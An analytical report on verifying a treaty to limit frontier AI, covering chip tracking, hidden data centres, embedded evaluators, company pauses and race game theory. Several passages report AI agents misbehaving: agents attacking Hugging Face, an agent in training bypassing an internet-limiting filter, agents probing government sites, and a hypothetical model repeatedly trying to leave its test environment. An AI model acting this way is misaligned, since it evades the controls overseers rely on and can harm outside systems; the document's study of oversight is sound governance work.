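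In 1997 the IAEA's members responded by adopting the Model Additional Protocol. States that voluntarily accept it give inspectors more information and access to more places, which helps inspectors look for undeclared activity. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Even with the extra access, the agency takes a long time to conclude that a country is hiding nothing. In its report on 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both full safeguards and the protocol. For 61 of the others, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

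Inspectors can also lose access they once had. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This is more than ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of material from which a nuclear bomb could be made. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to the Arab News article *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

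In February, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Two months later, four Western governments were still demanding that Iran let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026). The draft treaty to halt superintelligence allows strikes on data centres as a last resort. Iran's example suggests that such a strike could destroy some of a country's chips and leave inspectors unable to find the rest.

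### Counting chips instead of plutonium

In an AI treaty, advanced chips would correspond to fissile material, data centres to nuclear plants, and trained models to finished weapons.

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium, which dozens of countries have in the ground. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory they need. Chips are also easier to count, because each can have a serial number. The number of chips on record should therefore exactly match the number found, whereas plutonium records are harder to match because some of the material sticks in pipes as dust.

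Existing chips would be difficult to account for, because companies installed millions of them before anyone kept records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the world's chips, some 20,000 would be missing.

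Chips also have far more lawful uses than weapons-grade uranium. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% in a country that runs only power stations knows that something is wrong. But the inspector can't infer a violation from AI chips in heavy use, because their owner may only be using them to serve customers.

A week after an illegal training run ends and the chips return to commercial use, an inspector would find little evidence of the run unless a device on the chips or the network had recorded it. Nuclear material, by contrast, retains physical evidence of how it was processed. In 1992 North Korea declared a tiny amount of plutonium, but the IAEA's analysis of samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

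For verification, the biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. A stocktaking can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model has been copied, because the original is still there. Counting chips can limit who is able to train or run a powerful model, but it cannot show how many copies exist.

An AI treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink every year as training methods improved, whereas the IAEA's significant quantities for uranium date from 1980.

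### Three tasks, and the weakest of them

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, divide checking an AI treaty into three tasks. Inspectors must stop anyone from acquiring chips outside the treaty's system of control, detect chips that are already outside it, and prevent chips inside it from leaving it and being used for forbidden work. The MIRI draft covers all three tasks, so it is a good test case.

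The draft would require every new AI chip to be tracked from the factory to a monitored building, to prevent uncontrolled acquisition. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for now, because inspectors could halt production at the few factories involved if tracking failed. Some chips will still be smuggled. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had uncovered a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. A treaty that both the exporting and importing governments wanted to enforce should prevent more smuggling than export controls that China opposes.

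Preventing escape also looks feasible. Inspectors and cameras would watch the declared chips, and devices would measure their power use and network traffic. If these checks were not enough, the draft would require owners to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This is a convincing last resort, since a chip without power cannot train anything. But the host government controls the building and could expel the inspectors, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how other countries should respond.

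Detecting hidden computing capacity is the weakest part of verification. The draft includes six detection methods, including satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers, and their usefulness depends on the size of the facility. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each facility would need to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 operations, if its chips ran as fast as Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip limit.

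| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

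Satellite detection becomes unreliable somewhere below 10,000 chips. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images and tested it on a sample of known sites. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Electricity records can't single out small facilities either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip facility. The draft treaty would control any group of more than 16 chips, but the smallest facility that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times that size.

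Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than open research, but sites would be harder to find if their owners deliberately hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of up to 100,000 chips. Two of the eight proposals they compared include no measures for finding hidden chips.

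This is less alarming than the table suggests, because Scher and colleagues set their limit far below the compute used for today's best models. A hidden facility of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. It would need supplies and staff throughout, and inspectors would have time to hear rumours of it. But if better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a run started two years later could produce an equally capable model in about four months. Satellite monitoring therefore protects a treaty well only if research progress also slows.

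### Checking limits on research

The draft treaty bans some research for this reason, and its lead author has since examined how the ban could be enforced. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. It informally ranks the mechanisms within each group, weighing their usefulness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the work needed to develop them.

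| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Channels and rewards for whistleblowers | Somebody inside has to come forward |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI that reviews their code | Developers might trick it or bypass it |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | It cannot reach hidden data centres |
| Spread of dangerous AI and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Testers cannot yet establish the most a model can do |

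Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is for leaders to declare publicly that secret AI projects are a serious offence.

Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also promise asylum to an informant's family, which would matter most in countries where speaking out is dangerous. Lie detectors rank near the bottom of these methods because scientists have not established that they work for screening.

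He favours automated checks for companies that declare themselves. An AI would read all their code and research documents and flag anything that looked forbidden. His second choice is human auditors who work full time inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Employees could also sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, which would be cheap but useless against a competent cheat.

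Much AI research needs very few chips. Scher cites an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the models' new methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so much of the research it forbids could be done on unmonitored chips.

Besides running small experiments, a secret team would want time on a large cluster, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and some of the most important ones show their value only at scale. Most large clusters would be monitored, which is why Scher puts the review of training runs at the top of its group. Inspectors would check whether each run used a method unknown before the treaty. A new method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

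Researchers are easier to find than small experiments. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, and guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut that work to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He admits that this is speculative. The advantage disappears as AI takes over the research, because a secret project that today needs both rare experts and chips might then need only chips and a stolen model. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than monitoring a person, though.

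Scher is unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify and calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge, which agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion. The two works are not fully independent, because Koopmanschap and Barten build on Scher's earlier research. But both works come from organisations that want strict limits on AI, so neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate how hard verification would be.

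### What exists and what is still a design

Guarding the data centre itself is the most mature part of the system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates jointly monitored entrances as highly feasible within two years. Data centres already have fences and cameras, so inspectors would mainly need access to the existing cameras or cameras of their own. There is a precedent in arms control treaties, under which American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2009 and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are small enough to carry in a bag, so guards at a data centre would have to search people as well as trucks.

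Companies already use some of the monitoring software. AI developers run programs that look for forbidden requests from users, and cloud companies offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list of forbidden requests would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the program was monitoring every chip would be much harder.

Methods built into the chips are less advanced. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce a signed statement of the software and settings they started with, which helps customers confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips. In late 2025 the company also developed optional software that can help show which country a chip is in. Inspectors could not use either to determine whether a chip is training a forbidden model. Both also belong to a product designed to protect the owner against outsiders, whereas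 under a treaty the owner might be the one cheating. In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers defeated some of the protections that the signed statements rely on. Inspectors would therefore still need cameras and seals around the chips.

Scher also describes a way to let chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

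Rerunning part of a declared training run is the most promising way to check how chips were used. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the work and compare the results. If the records for 5% of the intervals were false, an inspector who checked 59 intervals would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not grow with the length of the run, which limits the work of inspection. But the results may differ slightly even when the developer is honest, so the parties would have to agree on how large a difference counts as cheating. The method also cannot detect training on undeclared chips.

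### Inspection against secrecy

To rerun a training interval, an inspector needs the developer's code, its data and a copy of the model, which are what a competitor would most like to steal. A data centre may also be handling records from banks and hospitals, or working for the armed forces. A government that was obeying the treaty could refuse inspections to protect these secrets, and one that was breaking it could claim the same reason.

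One remedy is to choose checks that reveal little about how developers train their models, such as counting chips, watching gates and confirming that machines are switched off. A treaty that kept many chips idle would therefore be easier to check than one that allowed supervised training, although its economic cost would be much higher.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict in plants that enrich uranium. The centrifuge designs are secret for commercial reasons and because they would help others build a bomb. Under arrangements that six governments and two inspectorates negotiated in the early 1980s, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. They follow agreed routes and check for signs of forbidden enrichment, but do not study the machines.

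For AI, Scher proposes that the automated reviewer report only information relevant to the treaty. It might tell the inspectors that a program contains a forbidden training method without showing them the program. The developer would have to trust that the reviewer leaked nothing else, and the inspectors would have to trust that it had received the real code and that nobody had tricked it. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove a fact about a training run without revealing the run.

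Britain and Norway worked on the same problem of trust from 2007, in a project on dismantling nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but detailed measurements would reveal its design. The two countries developed a device that takes the measurements inside a closed box and shows only a green or a red light. They built it jointly because the host feared that it would reveal secrets, while the inspectors feared that it would give false results. They practised with a harmless radioactive source, so neither country had to expose a weapon.

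American and Chinese engineers could start with an open model, which has no secrets to protect. One team would train it on a small cluster and break an agreed rule in some runs, and the other would try to catch the violations using a reviewer the two teams had built together. If the reviewer failed, both governments would learn this before either had to depend on it.

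## Agreements among companies to slow down

Governments would need years to negotiate inspections of this kind. The few companies that build frontier models could in principle slow down sooner by agreeing among themselves. In 2026 some of their employees and chief executives began to call for such an agreement. By early December several companies had promised to accept outside checks, but none appeared to have agreed with a rival to slow down.

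### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and their number later passed 1,300. The programmer Simon Willison names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them.

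The letter asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories worried about recursive self-improvement at a time of intense competition and argued that no single company or country could slow down alone. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked Washington to prepare a way to slow development and did not ask anyone to use it yet.

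The letter was easy to sign because it committed no employer to anything. It is still useful evidence, because the employees who signed it see unreleased models and many would lose money in a slowdown. The US government has since agreed to talks with China about AI but does not appear to have started the effort the employees requested.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons, the growing role of AI in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out his plan:

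1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they can, although checking compliance would be difficult.

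Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with "employee-like" access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right". But he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

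Musk's version is much weaker than Amodei's. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it does not prevent accidents in internal tests like the one in July. It could also widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders know about.

Only the first step has made much progress. On the second, the American companies have promised to meet and discuss standards, but they have set no limit on how fast any company may develop AI. The third is up to governments, which so far have little more than the unfinished incident channel between the United States and China.

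In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to what legislation should contain and also described how good practices spread without any agreement. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to use it, which encourages everyone else to speed up. The method also seems less suited to policies that require large sacrifices, since a rival might copy a whistleblower rule to attract an engineer but would be less likely to give up three months of progress.

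Others doubt that Amodei should set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, though it does not show that the warning is false.

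### How an embedded evaluator would work

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much too early in development for such tests to catch it. A model could also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. And some risks depend on company procedures that a tester cannot learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitors cover every running copy.

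An embedded evaluator would instead work inside the company for months. The evaluator could test copies of the model saved during training to see when an unwanted behavior appeared, and compare records of what the model did to earn its rewards with the alarms raised by the company's monitors. If the model had tried to leave its test environment 40 times and the monitors had flagged three of those attempts, the company would learn this before release.

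On 16 November OpenAI announced the first such arrangements, with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and later its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
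| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. Transluce says this is not "employee-level" access. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

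The terms are mixed on independence. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see valuable secrets, but a company could also use it to keep out its toughest critics. Unpaid work is also hard to sustain. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will fund the evaluators. One answer would be a levy on all frontier developers, with a separate body distributing the money.

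Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, a useful protection quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo has to leave out anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

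Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less if staff are afraid.

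Transluce's published terms do not give it the power to stop a training run. Its staff can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which has been able to delay releases since 2024. A serious finding might therefore have consequences, but the decision would still be OpenAI's. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. An evaluator who found something comparable at OpenAI could only warn the company and, with permission, the public.

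A stronger agreement would name a few events that automatically suspend a training run, such as an agent reaching an outside network, and let the evaluator confirm that the cause had been fixed before training resumed. This would avoid giving a small nonprofit a general veto over a very expensive run, and would leave less room for argument during an incident.

Time matters as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Apollo's team of six will have four months.

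Mother Jones concludes that an assessment is not independent if the company decides so much of what the assessors examine. Mowshowitz is more positive. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but agrees the terms fall short of what Altman promised. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to a different commitment, the White House Accord. The Accord calls for independent assessment but does not specify how much access the assessor gets.

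The closest comparison at Anthropic is METR's review of how much AI was speeding up research. But that review began well before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that it was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an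 outside auditor or evaluator will check them again, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

The Accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Accord's text allows that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later. The Accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an evaluator and negotiate its own terms. OpenAI has already agreed different terms with each of its four evaluators.

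Even so, the Accord has wider support from American developers than the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed it but did not join the Call six weeks later. OpenAI's embedded assessments are the clearest step a company has taken under the Accord so far. On the government's side, Trump chose Jay Clayton in early October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The companies also promised regular meetings on standards, where they could in theory discuss the pace of development. But none of the Accord's four layers requires a company to slow down or prevents it from speeding up.

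### Pauses made alone

Companies' own policies had been moving away from unconditional restraint. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

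OpenAI had taken a similar step ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with High abilities, and also while it develops one with Critical abilities. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

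There is a reasonable argument for both clauses, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But two companies are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, and if each has promised to pause only when it has a significant lead, neither has to stop then, however dangerous their models have become.

The companies did stop some work in 2026, for other reasons:

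- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter that was supposed to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, announced a pause in all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), though the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government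 sites.
- OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters carried the news on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

All four pauses followed incidents or bad results inside the company, which paused to fix its own systems. None depended on what a competitor did. The writer M. G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Race officials decide when the yellow flag is withdrawn, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to resume.

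The pauses were probably expensive, and they show that a developer can halt a very large training run within days if it wants to. But they seem to have had little effect on the overall pace of development. OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled covers a period that included the August pause.

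The American government also forced some delays. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar abilities. Both companies obeyed without any assurance that their rivals would face the same treatment. An administration that rejects AI regulation has therefore already held back finished products that customers want, which would be the hardest thing for a pact among companies to achieve.

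### Why a joint slowdown is harder

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI leaders agree they may soon need to slow down, but that going first would put any company at too great a disadvantage. An agreement would solve this problem, but it could be illegal.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and good motives are a poor defence. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not overrule it. European law also covers agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros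 for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases, although the three had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the others.

A pact on AI would aim to protect the public, unlike the carmakers' agreement, which harmed public health. But a lawyer would still tell OpenAI and Anthropic not to agree with each other on how large their next models may be or when to release them. Sharing testing methods would carry much less legal risk. So would the industry standards body that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July, as long as each company still decides for itself what to build.

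Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But using the Act this way requires a president who wants the slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

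Investors are another obstacle, because people who buy shares at prices that assume rapid growth will not welcome a slower schedule. Karpf writes that Anthropic, as it prepared to list its shares, was advertising a potential market worth $30 trillion. xAI has raised $20 billion for computing infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but this legal form permits them to slow down without requiring it.

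Some companies reject the idea of agreeing to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown and seems to think each company can judge for itself when to wait, as Meta did when it delayed one of its models. He called the White House Accord, which fits this view, "a significant positive step". The argument is weak because Meta bears all the losses from waiting but only part of the harm from an accident.

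Nvidia signed the Accord too, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said at a conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He also said that developers who wanted to be safe should work in the open. Openness lets outsiders find faults, but it offers little protection against people misusing a dangerous model. Nvidia also sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

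Even if every American developer agreed, others would continue. Amodei's second step covers only democratic countries, and China's state-run *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, Alberto reports. A limit that American companies wrote and then asked China to accept would confirm that suspicion. Companies that publish their models' weights also complicate an agreement, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

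The Chinese companies might not catch up as quickly as this suggests. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If rivals depend heavily on distillation, they will slow down when the leaders do. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on it, and they also make their own discoveries. On this view, a joint delay of a few months by companies with a lead of six to 12 months would be a tolerable risk, but an open-ended delay would not.

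### What biologists did in 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Researchers hoped to use this recombinant DNA to make new medicines, but some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of 11 scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself.

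The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists appear to have obeyed it for the seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers would do the riskier work in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and would still not attempt a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller.

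AI shares some of these advantages. The first warnings came from people doing the work, and there are fewer frontier developers than there were laboratories able to recombine DNA. But most of the biologists worked at universities and had no product to sell, and a seven-month delay might lose them a discovery or a prize. The later rules came under commercial pressure. In 1977 a team at the University of California, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again with approved material.

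The NIH could also cut off grants to anyone who broke its guidelines. Frontier AI companies have no common funder, and their main common supplier, Nvidia, does not want to discipline them. The biologists' success also did not extend to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which was already setting up laboratories to apply the new genetics.

The biggest difference is that the scientists postponed Berg's two categories of experiment, which any biologist could identify, whereas companies that agreed to "pace the frontier" could argue for years about how fast was too fast. The biologists could also continue their work more safely by using weakened bacteria. AI developers can isolate a hacking test from the internet, but they do not know how to build a highly capable model that would be harmless if it escaped.

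Anthropic's pause in August was closer to the 1974 model than most later proposals were, because it named particular tests and training environments. The companies in the White House Accord could do the same jointly, for example by agreeing to run no hacking tests on computers with a route to the internet until evaluators had approved a common standard for isolating them, and to review the ban after six months. Each company would still decide what to build and when to sell it, so Zuckerberg and the antitrust authorities would have less reason to object.

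## What competition does to an agreement

A company that waits while its competitors carry on loses ground, and so does a country. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. In the first, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worth little without a penalty for breaking it. In the second, each side would rather stop if the other does too, and mainly needs to be convinced that the other will.

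### Two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the thinking that economies and armies need. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by neglecting safety. If either speeds up, both face the same extra danger.

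Suppose, for illustration, that arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to one in four. The table shows a country's expected payoff for different amounts of harm from the extra danger.

| Cost of the danger | The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
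|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold back | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Race | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | Race | 4 | 2 |

When the danger is set at 1, racing gives a country the higher payoff in both columns. Both countries therefore race and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is set at 4, a country does better to hold back if its rival does (6 against 4) and to race if its rival races (2 against 0). This is the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because in either case neither country gains by switching alone.

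Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the gain from racing is 0.25 × 8 = 2. In general the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of being first and second, and x is the slower country's chance of being first. If the danger reduces a country's payoff by less than this gain, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it reduces it by more, they face a stag hunt. Greater fear of AI therefore favours an agreement, while a larger prize for being first or a larger advantage from cutting corners works against one. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding cumulative dangers to a race model could create the conditions for cooperation.

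Distrust can still start a race in a stag hunt. With the numbers above, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the danger lowered payoffs by 8 instead of 4, 25% would be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2025) think the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, and conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement. With their illustrative payoffs, a likelihood of only about 11% is enough for a country to hold back.

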